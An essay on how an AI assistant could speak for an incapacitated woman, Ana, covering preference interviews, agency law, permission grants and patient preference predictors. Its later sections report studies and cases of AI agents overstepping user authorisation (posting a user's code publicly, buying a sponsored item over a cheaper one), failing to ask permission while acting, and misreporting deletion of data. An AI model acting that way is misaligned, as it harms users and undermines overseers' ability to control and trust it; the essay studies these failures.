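Nobody can ask a person everything, so the order of questions matters. A rough way to rank them is to multiply three guesses: the chance that someone will ask the assistant the question, the chance that the assistant would get it wrong without having asked the person, and the harm of a wrong answer. Suppose Ana has a 2% chance of being unconscious when a doctor needs to know whether she wants dialysis, her assistant has a 30% chance of misjudging her, and a wrong answer would do a thousand times the harm of ordering the wrong lunch. Dialysis scores 6, while a lunch order that is certain to come up, with a 10% chance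 of error, scores 0.1. The assistant should therefore ask Ana about dialysis first, because her everyday requests are unlikely to reveal her views on it.

The interviewer should also ask who should decide if Ana cannot, and how far that person may depart from her answers. A power of attorney can make the appointment formal. The dialysis patients described earlier gave answers ranging from no leeway to complete leeway. Little is known about how long people hold to such answers. The review *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* found only three studies of preferences about decision-making.

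### Ratings, dilemmas and reasons

For a value rating, Ana scores how much independence matters to her on a scale from 1 to 10. For a dilemma, she reads about a situation and says what she would do in it. For an open question, she gives her reasons in her own words.

Ratings are quick to collect and easy to compare from year to year. But a woman who rates independence 9 might refuse dialysis because it would take over her week, or accept it because six weeks of treatment might restore her independence. Asking her to choose in a specific dilemma settles that case, and recording her reason helps with similar ones. If she says "I can put up with anything that ends", her reason applies to many decisions besides dialysis.

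A small test can easily mislead about whether adding dilemmas and written reasons to ratings improves predictions of a patient's answers. Suppose 12 patients each answer five further questions, and a model predicts 39 of the 60 answers correctly from ratings alone and 48 when it also has the dilemmas and written reasons.

The model's accuracy rises from 65% to 80%. If the 60 answers were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the higher figure would run from about 68% to 88%. But a patient who is easy to predict once is probably easy to predict again. With a correlation of 0.3 between results for the same patient, the 60 answers carry only as much information as

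60 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 27

independent ones, and the interval widens to about 62–91%.

The nine extra correct answers could also all come from two patients. A result like this would support collecting dilemmas and reasons, but it would be only weak evidence of how much they help.

Choices without reasons may be of little use to a language model. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 of one person's decisions about who should receive a kidney, then had them predict that person's other decisions. The examples produced little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same examples reached 82% accuracy in the version of the task that required a choice and 76% in the version that allowed indecision. The 20 choices therefore contained enough information, but the language models failed to use it. This is a good reason to store each choice in a structured form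 that a simpler program can also read, alongside the person's reasons.

It is also unclear how many dilemmas are enough. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples of a patient's choices between two treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. With five examples, it predicted 53% of further choices, barely better than chance. With ten it reached 64%, and then the gains levelled off, although it reached about 70% in a separate experiment with 28 examples. The 50 patients were synthetic, generated from real cancer patients' answers, and GPT-4 is now an old model, so ten dilemmas is only a starting point.

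GPT-4 did better when the options differed more noticeably. A short interview should therefore concentrate on close calls, where a representative is most likely to go wrong. An interviewer can find them by changing a single fact until the person's answer changes. Ana might accept dialysis for six weeks and for six months but refuse it for life. Knowing roughly where her answer changes is more useful than having five identical answers.

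### How questions change the answers

For *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) watched fifteen adults in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, build this kind of record. Each trained a prototype called ACPAgent to speak for them. ACP stands for *advance care planning*, which means discussing and recording wishes for future treatment. The participants chose the activities and goals of care that mattered to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life.

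The participants then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives disagreeing. In each, they said whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. They saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons only after answering, and could correct it before the next scenario.

Participants said that details of the scenario had influenced 57 of their 75 decisions, and nine of the 15 revised at least one preference during the five rounds. The activities they valued hardly changed, but their goals and trade-off ratings did. After a scenario about long dependency and a nursing home, one woman cut her ratings for both pain and cost from 5 to 1. Some people edited their preferences to steer the agent, so some of the nine may not have changed their minds. Even so, a rating that someone gives before considering a specific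 case may no longer reflect their views an hour later.

Participants agreed with 86.7% of the agent's recommendations after reading its reasoning. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page for a tool that learns from similar scenarios, repeats this figure as an early result. In the round-by-round results, the agent matched the participant's own first answer in 56 of 75 cases, or 75%. In nine more cases, the participant first chose the opposite and then switched to the agent's view.

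Even 75% is only slightly better than a rule that ignores who is answering. Predicting "yes" for everyone in the first two scenarios and "no" for everyone in the last three would have matched 53 of the 75 answers, and the agent, with all its personal information, matched three more. The rule benefits from hindsight, but it is also roughly what anyone would guess from the prognoses. The agent ran on GPT-4o and used only the latest round of inputs, so a newer model with the full history might do better.

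The nine reversals are harder to interpret. One participant said that the agent gave her "words to describe what I'm feeling". Kenny Choo, who led the research, warns in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* that high agreement may only mean that people are going along with the model, and that a person who adopts its phrasing may adopt its position too. Some of the nine may equally have been persuaded by a good argument. An interviewer could learn more by asking again a week later without showing the agent's answer, and should keep both replies.

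### How long an answer stays good

The systematic review *Stability of end-of-life preferences* (Auriemma and colleagues, 2014) supported the view that these preferences are mostly stable. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion from 25 later studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of those studies, at least half the patients changed a goal or preference at least once. Murali and colleagues say the earlier reviews relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart.

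Part of the disagreement is a matter of arithmetic. The newer review counts any change at any time, and more interviews give people more chances to change. Suppose a patient would say yes on 90% of occasions, whatever the date. The chance that her answers are not all the same in *n* interviews is

1 − 0.9ⁿ − 0.1ⁿ.

The chance that her answers differ at least once is 18% for two interviews and 52% for seven, the largest number of interviews in any of the studies. Yet her underlying view has not changed, and her first answer is as good a guide after several years as it was the next day. Real patients do change their minds as well, but counting everyone who ever gave a different answer cannot separate real changes of mind from inconsistent answers. Among the 15 better studies, each additional assessment was associated with a rise of about seven percentage points in the share of patients who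 changed.

The same regression found no statistically significant link between change and either the length of follow-up or the time between assessments. That does not prove that old answers are safe to rely on, because the estimate for each extra month between assessments was a rise of five points, with a confidence interval from a fall of one point to a rise of 11. Individual studies offer more useful evidence about events, linking change to a recent hospital stay, psychological distress and a mistaken idea of the prognosis. In one study, fewer than a quarter of patients changed their goals when researchers asked them twice over six years. In another, terminally ill patients' will to live fluctuated when researchers asked every 12 hours.

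Ana's assistant could therefore review her answers every year, but it should mainly ask again after events that tend to change minds, such as a diagnosis or a friend's death. If she answers in distress, it should ask again after the distress has passed. It should not assume that her broad goals will outlast her specific choices, because Murali and colleagues found no difference in how often the two changed.

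They conclude that planning should prepare patients and families to make decisions when they arise, instead of relying on earlier documents. This is sensible for a patient who will be awake. If she is sedated, her family still has to decide without her, and what she said earlier may be the best evidence they have.

Even a new record may not help its readers predict the person's wishes. Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, randomly assigned 401 outpatients aged 65 or over, each with a surrogate they had chosen, to five groups. The surrogates, mostly spouses and children, predicted the patient's wishes about four treatments in nine illness scenarios. One group of surrogates had no directive to read. The other four groups read a directive the patient had completed, based on either scenarios or values, with or without discussing it with the patient. None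 of these four groups predicted significantly better than the first, in any scenario or for any treatment.

The directives probably did not fail because they were out of date, since patients completed them as part of the trial. The surrogates probably also had room to improve, since Funer and Hempeler cite a systematic review in which surrogates misjudged about a third of patients' preferences. Perhaps a wife of forty years trusts her own picture of her husband more than a form. An AI's general idea of what people want can override a record just as easily. Discussion made some pairs in the trial feel that the surrogate understood the patient better, but it did not make the predictions more accurate, so a surrogate's confidence is a poor sign that a record has worked.

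### Storing the answer

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) proposes a system that retrieves a patient's own statements verbatim, each with its date, context and source. The alternative is to fine-tune a language model on her writing, which means training it further until its output resembles hers. Fine-tuning spreads her statements across the model's parameters, so nobody can reliably trace an answer back to a particular statement.

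Marchegiani gives the example of Alice, who for most of her life belonged to a church that taught that withdrawing life support from paralysed people was a sin. She often repeated this teaching. More recently she told a close friend that she had doubts, but she kept giving her family the old view because she feared their judgement. A model fine-tuned on her statements would probably reproduce the view she expressed most often. Recording the date and audience of each statement lets a reader see that her doubts are more recent and probably more candid.

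How often someone says something is also a poor measure of how strongly she believes it, so the interviewer should ask her directly. A score from 1 to 10 is a start, but it is more informative to ask what would change her mind and whether she would want her answer followed if her doctor and her sister both disagreed. The record should also include what she believed the relevant facts to be. Ana's email about her friend would have been much easier to use with a note saying whether she thought dialysis always lasts for life.

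Quoting people verbatim still leaves room for error. Marchegiani's sample results list Alice's registration as an organ donor as a sign that she may not have wanted life-sustaining treatment, and an email in which she tells new colleagues that her faith is a big part of who she is as a sign that she may have. Neither is about life support, so sorting them into "for" and "against" is an inference, which the record should keep separate from her words. Searching old messages can also expose an affair or another person's secret. Interviewing people about their wishes carries less of this risk, because they know what they are putting on record.

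### Directives before predictions

Funer and Hempeler argue that developers should put as much effort into helping people write directives as into predicting what they would have written. A directive records a preference that the patient actually formed, rather than a statistical estimate of what she would prefer. Signing it is also itself a decision, as it was with Ana's directive. Funer and Hempeler cite an argument that making a predictor accurate enough might take more effort than persuading people to write directives.

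Many people never write an advance directive, and the directives that do exist are often too vague to settle the case at hand. An AI could talk someone through possible illnesses, explain treatments in simpler language, point out conflicting answers and store the result where hospital staff will find it. Funer and Hempeler warn that it could also steer people towards particular choices, oversimplify trade-offs or present invented medical information as fact. One tool they describe would tell users what percentage of similar people choose CPR. That may help someone who has never considered the question, but it may also influence them to choose what the majority chose.

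They admit that efforts to promote advance care planning have had mixed results, and Ditto and colleagues' trial gives reason to doubt that better documents will improve relatives' predictions. The argument for directives is stronger when the representative only has to relay the person's recorded views. If Ana has signed a refusal that covers the case, the assistant can pass it on without predicting anything. Predictors that work without such a record are then needed only for questions that nobody thought to ask.

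### Approving predictions in advance

In *Beyond presumed autonomy*, Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya, who both work in critical care, propose combining the two. People who still have capacity would consent to a personalised predictor, then confirm that the resulting living will, a directive about treatment near the end of life, fits their values and changing preferences. They think it would probably be wrong to hand a patient's autonomy to such a tool completely and without checks.

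The proposal's strength depends on what the person approves. Suppose the assistant drafts the sentence "I would accept three months of dialysis if recovery were likely", and Ana reads and signs it. The sentence is now her own decision, even though the assistant drafted it. Suppose instead that she approves 20 predictions and lets the model answer a twenty-first question on its own. She has permitted a guess on that question rather than decided it. Her approvals are some evidence that the model guesses well, but 20 test questions leave a wide margin of error. If the company then replaces the model, she needs to test the new one.

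People may also approve too readily. ACPAgent's recommendation differed from the participant's own answer 19 times, and in nine of those cases the participant then accepted the recommendation. Those nine made up 14% of the 65 recommendations that participants accepted. These participants had already given their own answers, whereas someone who sees only the prediction has nothing to compare it with. Ana should therefore answer each question before she sees the prediction. Where the two differ, the record should include both, with her reason for keeping or changing her answer.

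### A record for Ana

Suppose that Ana had spent half an hour with her assistant in March 2026, while she was well. Two of the entries might look like this:

| | Dialysis | Sale of the co-operative's building |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "If your kidneys failed and you couldn't speak, would you want dialysis for six weeks? Six months? Life?" | "Would you support a sale?" |
| Answer, before any prediction | Six weeks: yes. Six months: yes, if doctors expect recovery. Life: no. | "Not to a developer. Anyone else, I don't know yet." |
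| Reason, in her words | "I can put up with anything that ends." | "People would lose their homes. I haven't thought about other buyers." |
| Conviction | Certain about six weeks. Might accept it for life after talking to someone who has lived that way for years. | Certain about developers. No view on anyone else. |
| What she believed | Failed kidneys sometimes recover. She had visited one dialysis patient. | The only offer came from a developer. |
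| Leeway | Her sister may override the answer about life, but not the one about six weeks. | None. The assistant should not guess. |
| Ask again | After a kidney diagnosis or hospital stay, otherwise in March 2027 | When a new buyer appears |
| Source | Audio recording, 8 March 2026, at home, nobody else present | Same recording |

The assistant can answer the doctor's question from the dialysis entry. It can send him her "yes" to six weeks of dialysis, with the date and her reason, and tell him that she was certain. Her refusal of dialysis for life is useful evidence, but it would be binding only if she put it in a valid directive.

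In the entry about the sale, she deliberately left the question open. Her letter against the developer could have led someone to guess either that she would accept other buyers or that she would refuse them. With the entry, the assistant can instead tell the board that in March she had not made up her mind about other buyers and had asked it not to guess.

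## Deciding what the representative may say

Suppose Ana's assistant has a verbatim record from March of what she said about the sale, but she never said who the assistant could share it with. *Authority* is what the principal has permitted the representative to say or commit to, which is separate from what the principal thinks. Even if Ana would have liked a contract, the assistant may have no right to sign it.

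### What she allowed and what others may assume

American courts often rely on the American Law Institute's summary of agency law, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Under it, an agent has *actual authority* if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what the principal has conveyed that she wants him to act that way. She doesn't have to spell out every step. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a boss who at three in the afternoon tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone. The assistant chooses a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. He probably had authority to choose it, because the job was urgent and the boss had set no budget.

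This *implied authority* has limits. Open Casebook, an online collection of law teaching texts, gives the example of a mechanic whose customer asks for a brake repair. She can pick her own socket wrench, but she can't open a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Likewise, if Ana told her assistant to keep the co-operative's business moving, it could reasonably conclude that she wanted it to send round an agenda, but not that she wanted it to take a position on selling the building.

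Under the legal doctrine of *apparent authority*, a deal can bind a principal who never approved it if her own words or conduct led the audience to reasonably believe that someone may act for her. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for American juries, this authority can "never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". So if an assistant writes "I am authorised to speak for Ana", that claim alone gives the board no reason to rely on it. But the board does have a reason if Ana let the assistant answer the board from her account for six years and always honoured what it agreed.

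Actual authority depends on what Ana told the assistant, while apparent authority depends on what she showed the board. If she privately tells the assistant to make no promises and it makes one anyway, the board may still be able to hold her to the promise. To prevent that, she has to tell the board about the limit as well.

### When the principal loses capacity

Desai and Riedl quote a comment in the Restatement that explains why ordinary authority lapses when the principal loses capacity. The principal's right of control depends on her being able to assess the agent's work, instruct him and dismiss him. If she can do none of these, she has lost her protection against a bad agent.

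Under the American Law Institute's rule, an incapacitated principal's agent loses authority only when he has notice that the incapacity is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable. Ana's sedation is temporary and no court is involved, so her assistant's authority might continue. But another rule ends authority as soon as circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to his acting for her. A standing instruction to send the board its papers would probably survive a short sedation, but an instruction to negotiate the sale probably would not, because Ana would have given it expecting to read each offer.

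An AI may also not know that anything has changed. A human agent would hear that Ana was in hospital, while her assistant may notice only that she has stopped answering.

A *durable power of attorney* avoids these doubts. This written document lets an agent's authority continue after the principal loses capacity, or begin at that point. Many American states have adopted a standard statute on such documents. The West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* imposes three duties that the document cannot remove. The agent must follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as he actually knows them, and otherwise act in her best interest. He must also act in good faith and stay within the authority she granted.

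Whitton (2013), the scholar responsible for drafting the Act as its reporter, explains in *Understanding Duties and Conflicts of Interest* that expectations come first because the drafters preferred substituted judgment wherever it is possible. The principal doesn't have to write her expectations down, and Whitton warns that doing so may leave them "frozen in time". In one of Whitton's examples, Douglas appoints his wife, with whom he has made financial decisions for years, and names their son as her successor. The son doesn't know how much help his parents have given his brother and sister. Under the same document, the wife could act on what she knows Douglas expects, while the son would often have to decide by his father's best interest instead.

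Ana's assistant is somewhere between the two. It has read far more of her correspondence than most relatives have, but the statute refers to expectations "actually known", and a prediction based on six years of email may not count as knowledge. The fallback also helps little with statements, because what is best for Ana may not be what she thinks.

A durable power of attorney would not by itself solve Ana's problem at the co-operative. Under the Restatement, if a person cannot delegate an act, it does not count as that person's act when an agent performs it. The co-operative's rules determine whether a chair can send someone to vote for her. Ana also cannot appoint the assistant as her attorney, because a machine or computer program cannot legally be an agent, as Kleinberger's (2011) textbook states. She would have to appoint a human, who might then use the assistant as a tool.

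### Who answers for an AI's words

If the program is not an agent, somebody else has to answer for what it says. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could get a discount, which the airline then refused him. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives". As Desai and Riedl recount, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and ordered the airline to compensate him for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they rely on.

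The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It also concerned a chatbot on the company's own website, so there was little doubt whose chatbot it was. Its main lesson for Ana is that a false statement can cost money even without a contract. If her assistant falsely tells the housing charity that she supports its offer, and the charity pays for a survey as a result, it may have a complaint.

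With a personal assistant, it is less clear who should pay. According to Vogel, California law now stops companies from escaping civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but it does not settle how to divide liability between the user and the companies behind the product. Under the UN's 2024 model law on automated contracting, a system's actions count as those of the person who uses it for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. This rule is reasonable for someone who sends an assistant to buy a sofa, but harder to justify for Ana, who may only have left hers switched on.

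### Divided loyalty

A human agent owes the principal undivided loyalty. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, argue that an AI cannot give it, because several parties shape what it does. One company trains the model, another may run it, a developer adds instructions and tools, and the user writes a request without seeing most of this. *AI Agents and the Law* gives an example of what can result. A user wants an item for less than $500, and the agent finds it at $425 and at $450. It buys the $450 one because its developer has a deal with that seller, and the user never learns of the cheaper offer. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.

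They add that AI agents also fall short of a human agent's other duties. An AI agent cannot report reliably on its own conduct. For example, one told a researcher that it had deleted some names from its memory, but they were still in the current session. The threat of a lawsuit cannot deter it, since it has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. Making it perfectly loyal to the user would be dangerous, because it would ignore the developer's safety rules whenever the user wanted it to.

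Desai and Riedl accept that software is not a legal agent, since it neither consents to the role nor fears liability. But they argue that agency law can still give engineers a specification to build into the product, listing harms to avoid and goals to meet. Software is in some ways easier to control than a human agent, who can keep quiet about what they have done. Developers can make software report its actions, and the interfaces through which programs send each other requests can reject orders outside set limits. Desai and Riedl also want developers to train models to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, which current training largely leaves out.

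The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cheong and colleagues object mainly to treating AI agents as if they already met the legal standard, and they too call for better technical records and clearer responsibility. But part of Desai and Riedl's solution is to give users better explanations so that they can correct or reverse what an agent does, and Ana can't read an explanation. She is protected only by controls that work without her, such as an email system that blocks the assistant's messages to anyone outside the board.

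AI developers have published rules on whom a model serves. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, lets the businesses that deploy Claude restrict what it does for users, but not turn it against users' basic interests. If Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. OpenAI, as noted earlier, leaves a dot's limits to its user. Rules like these help to establish whose side Ana's assistant is on when a buyer writes, but they don't give the assistant permissions that Ana hasn't given it.

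### Whether AI agents stay within their authority

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built a test called AuthorizationBench from 44 documented cases in which an AI agent went beyond its user's instructions. For each case they wrote down the instruction, what would count as finishing the job, and which actions lay outside it. In one case, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's code there from the user's account. The team varied the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure to turn the 44 cases into 286 tasks. They ran each task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs.

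The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6% for the worst, which used GLM 5.3. Among completed runs, 19.1% included overreach, so finishing the job did not indicate that an agent had stayed within bounds. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led to overreach more often than malicious instructions planted in the agent's material (23.5% versus 17.6%).

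These figures do not measure how often agents overstep in everyday use, because every task was derived from a case where an agent had already done so. The test also left the forbidden action technically possible, so only the agent's own reading of the instruction could prevent it. But an assistant with full access to Ana's mailbox is in the same position.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and subject. Since the agents chose when to ask, some of the gap may reflect the kinds of task that prompt a question. A simulated user was also always available, and refused every request to exceed the instructions.

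Agents cannot be relied on to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, each with a proposed action. The models could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In 48 of the scenarios, they also had to carry out the task with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when doing the task than when judging a proposal. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Still, a model that says it would check with Ana first may well not do so.

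Explicit rules worked much better. Pochampally gave three of the models written policies that settled each case, and they made the right decision 97.3–100% of the time. All six errors were unnecessary questions, the safer kind of error. However, the cases were short and artificial, and users report worse experiences with real work. Of the complaints classified in *Babysitting AI Agents*, 13.0% were about an agent ignoring an explicit instruction, 7.5% were about work outside the task, and 4.2% were about an agent taking a consequential action without asking. These complaints don't measure how often agents fail, but they are a good reason to back up a written rule with a technical block.

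### Asking when nobody can answer

An obvious rule for a cautious assistant is to ask whenever it is unsure, and people like this rule and readily choose it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The 35 people in the third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

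The people who wrote rules blocked less overreach than those who approved each action, by about 20 percentage points. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the question came they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, the users had personally approved 133. (Yan added some people to this group without random assignment, so the comparison is not a clean experiment.)

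Suppose these 35 people had been unconscious. Their rules told the agent to ask before taking 199 of the 245 overreaching actions. If the agent took silence as a yes, those 199 would go ahead, along with 15 that "allow" rules had already let through, or 87% of the total. If it took silence as a no, only the 15 would go ahead, or 6%. However, this would also stall roughly five of the 11 actions that the task required, since each person answered about 10.9 questions and only about 5.7 of them concerned overreach.

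When the principal is absent, an "ask" rule therefore has the same effect as the agent's default for unanswered questions. Taking silence as a no is much safer, but it would leave Ana's assistant unable even to tell the board that she is away. She can avoid this by answering some of the questions in advance, while she is well. A *closed list* states what the assistant may say and to whom, and forbids everything else. The models in Pochampally's tests followed explicit rules of this sort well. An open-ended instruction such as "use your judgment on routine matters" would bring back the ambiguity in which agents overstep.

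No list will cover everything, so Ana should also name a human deputy for the assistant to ask. Agency law provides for this. Under the Restatement, an agent must follow lawful instructions from the principal and from people the principal designates. Her deputy chair would be a poor choice, since he may want the sale to go through. Even a disinterested deputy may approve too much. In Yan's study, users who had written rules approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, and those actions affected their own simulated money and messages. The deputy should therefore be able to release something Ana wrote or stop a message, but not decide what she thinks.

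The permission also needs an expiry date, because the assistant may not find out that Ana's condition has become permanent or that she has died. Without one, it could keep answering the board for years from an account that nobody has closed.

Finally, the assistant should by default make no new commitments. The board can correct its minutes if the assistant quotes the wrong letter, but a buyer who has exchanged contracts will not simply give them up. Under this rule, a good offer may lapse while Ana is sedated, but the rest of the board can usually reduce that risk by negotiating in the co-operative's name, without claiming to know what she wants. If someone makes a deal for her without authority, she may be able to ratify it when she wakes.

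### A grant for Ana's co-operative

Suppose Ana had also signed a page of permissions after recording her views in March. Dilys Morgan, the co-operative's retired treasurer, no longer lives in the building and has no vote on the sale.

> These terms govern what my assistant may say to the co-operative when I can't answer. They apply from when Dilys Morgan tells the assistant in writing that I can't answer until I can answer again, I die, or 28 days pass, whichever comes first. Only I can extend this period. The assistant may tell board members that I am unavailable, without giving medical details. It may send them board papers, any letter I have already sent to the board, and my full entry of 8 March 2026 about the sale. It must include the date of anything I wrote. Dilys may stop any message, and she may release other things I wrote about the co-operative after reading them in context. She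 may not approve a guess about my views or add to these permissions. The assistant may not vote, sign, negotiate, accept or refuse an offer, or change a deadline for me, and it may not write to buyers or reporters. To anything else, it must reply: "Ana is unavailable, and I have no authority to answer this." If Dilys doesn't respond within two days, the answer is no. I have given every board member a copy of these terms. While they apply, please don't treat any message from my account as my vote or agreement. The assistant must keep every question, reply and decision by Dilys for me to read.

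The sixth clause deals with apparent authority. A board member who has read the page can hardly claim to have reasonably believed that the assistant could commit Ana to a sale. The log goes further than most statutes require. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) makes record-keeping a duty that the document cannot waive, but that duty is aimed at records of money and transactions, and Ana will also want to know what the assistant said about her.

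The page is not a durable power of attorney, and its legal force might depend on the co-operative's rules. This matters little, because the page lets the assistant pass on information but not change anyone's rights. Ana should still restrict her email account so that the assistant can send messages only to board members and Dilys. Otherwise the fourth clause depends entirely on the model following it.

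When the board asks about the housing charity's offer, the assistant can send the March entry. If the charity wants an answer by Friday, the board must decide without Ana or ask for more time in its own name. Suppose a board member asks whether Ana wrote anything else about housing charities, and the assistant finds an old email to a friend that praises one. The email is not on the list, so the assistant asks Dilys whether to share it. She might release it with its date, or decide that Ana meant it only for her friend.

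## Predicting an answer the person never gave

Suppose Ana never recorded her views in March. The doctor still wants to know tonight whether she would accept dialysis, and the mailbox seems to hold only the email about her friend. Anyone who answers for her has to predict what she would have said. Hospitals usually ask a relative to do this, so relatives' predictions are the baseline for judging an AI's.

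### How well relatives predict

Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient whether her husband guessed right, so they study people who can still answer. Patients say which treatments they would want in an imagined illness, and their surrogates separately predict the replies. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke, cannot breathe without a machine and will probably never wake. The question is whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops.

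*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of this kind, covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates correctly predicted the patient's treatment preferences 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and earlier conversations about the patient's wishes did not make surrogates more accurate.

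Surrogates are also poor judges of their own accuracy. *End-of-life decision-making confidence in surrogates of African-American dialysis patients is overly optimistic* found only a weak correlation (0.31) between a surrogate's confidence and how closely their values about life-sustaining treatment matched the patient's. Confidence was not significantly related to whether the two agreed on the goals of care.

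### Projection

Surrogates often predict what they would want themselves, which psychologists call *projection*. In *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, Marks and Arkes (2008) looked only at surrogates who had wrongly predicted a seriously ill patient's wishes. Of 144 who were wrong about resuscitation, 62.5% had predicted what they themselves wanted for the patient. Of 294 who were wrong about whether the patient would rather extend life or relieve pain, 88.4% had done so.

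With two options, about half of these matches could occur by chance, so the result for resuscitation is modest and the one for pain is striking. Neither result shows whether the belief or the wish came first. A wife who wrongly believes her husband wants to live as long as possible may want that for him because of her belief.

*Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (2007) compared what people wanted for themselves with what their spouses thought they wanted. Husbands and wives misreported their spouse's preference 13% of the time in a scenario involving cognitive impairment and 26% of the time in one involving physical pain, and they projected their own preferences onto the spouse. The pattern was similar for men and women, whether or not the couple had discussed the subject, and whether or not the spouse held a power of attorney for health care.

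Projection isn't always a mistake, since people who share a life often share opinions. But it is a less efficient way of guessing than it seems. Suppose a share *q* of people would refuse a certain treatment, and a wife's view tells us nothing about her husband's. If she answers for him with her own view, her chance of being right is

*q*² + (1 − *q*)².

When 80% of people would refuse, that comes to 68%. If she always gave the more common answer, she would be right 80% of the time. Real couples think more alike than this calculation assumes, and the match with the 68% in the review is a coincidence. Still, unless she and her husband think very much alike, she will be right more often if she answers as most people would than if she gives her own answer.

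Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019) note in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* that surrogates may also rely on a background they share with the patient instead of on anything specific to her. They had 90 pairs of relatives (spouses, siblings, or a parent and child) rank 47 statements about the end of life to see whether relatives could at least predict the patient's broader outlook, and found that they were not good at this either.

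A surrogate may also choose something other than what she predicts the person would choose. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* describes experiments in which people avoided a risk of death more when choosing for someone else than when choosing for themselves, even though they predicted that the other person's preferences were similar to their own. A doctor who asks Ana's sister "What should we do?" may therefore get a different answer from one who asks "What would Ana say?"

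### Predicting from similar people

A machine could simply predict that a patient would give the more common answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the same three researchers as the 2006 review, tested this approach. It used published opinion surveys to derive one rule, which predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise refuses it. On scenarios from the earlier studies, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates were right in 78.4%.

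Both figures exceed 68%, probably because the scenarios that suited the test were easier. Many of these scenarios gave no numerical prognosis, so the researchers had to count a word like "unlikely" as a refusal. Even so, people who had known the patient for years predicted no more accurately, on average, than a one-sentence generalization about Americans.

Annette Rid and David Wendler turned this idea into a formal proposal in 2014, the *patient preference predictor*. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, the method has three steps:

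1. Researchers survey a large number of people about their circumstances, health, values and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in various imagined illnesses.
2. A statistical model learns which characteristics go with which preferences.
3. When a patient loses capacity, a clinician enters her characteristics and her medical situation, and the model estimates the probability that she would want the treatment.

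Adding characteristics makes the comparison group more like the patient but also smaller. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups, so a survey of 5,000 people would have about five in each on average. The model's predictions therefore depend on assumptions, such as that religion affects preferences in much the same way for young and old people. If such an assumption is wrong, the extra detail may not help.

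### The Swiss test

Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first predictor of this kind to use machine learning. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing to predict whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information a hospital record would probably contain, and a third, "personalised" model used richer information about the person's preferences.

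The team trained each model on four fifths of the participants and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had served as the test. The best average accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. All three models, including the one that used only demographic facts, predicted better than the participants' partners.

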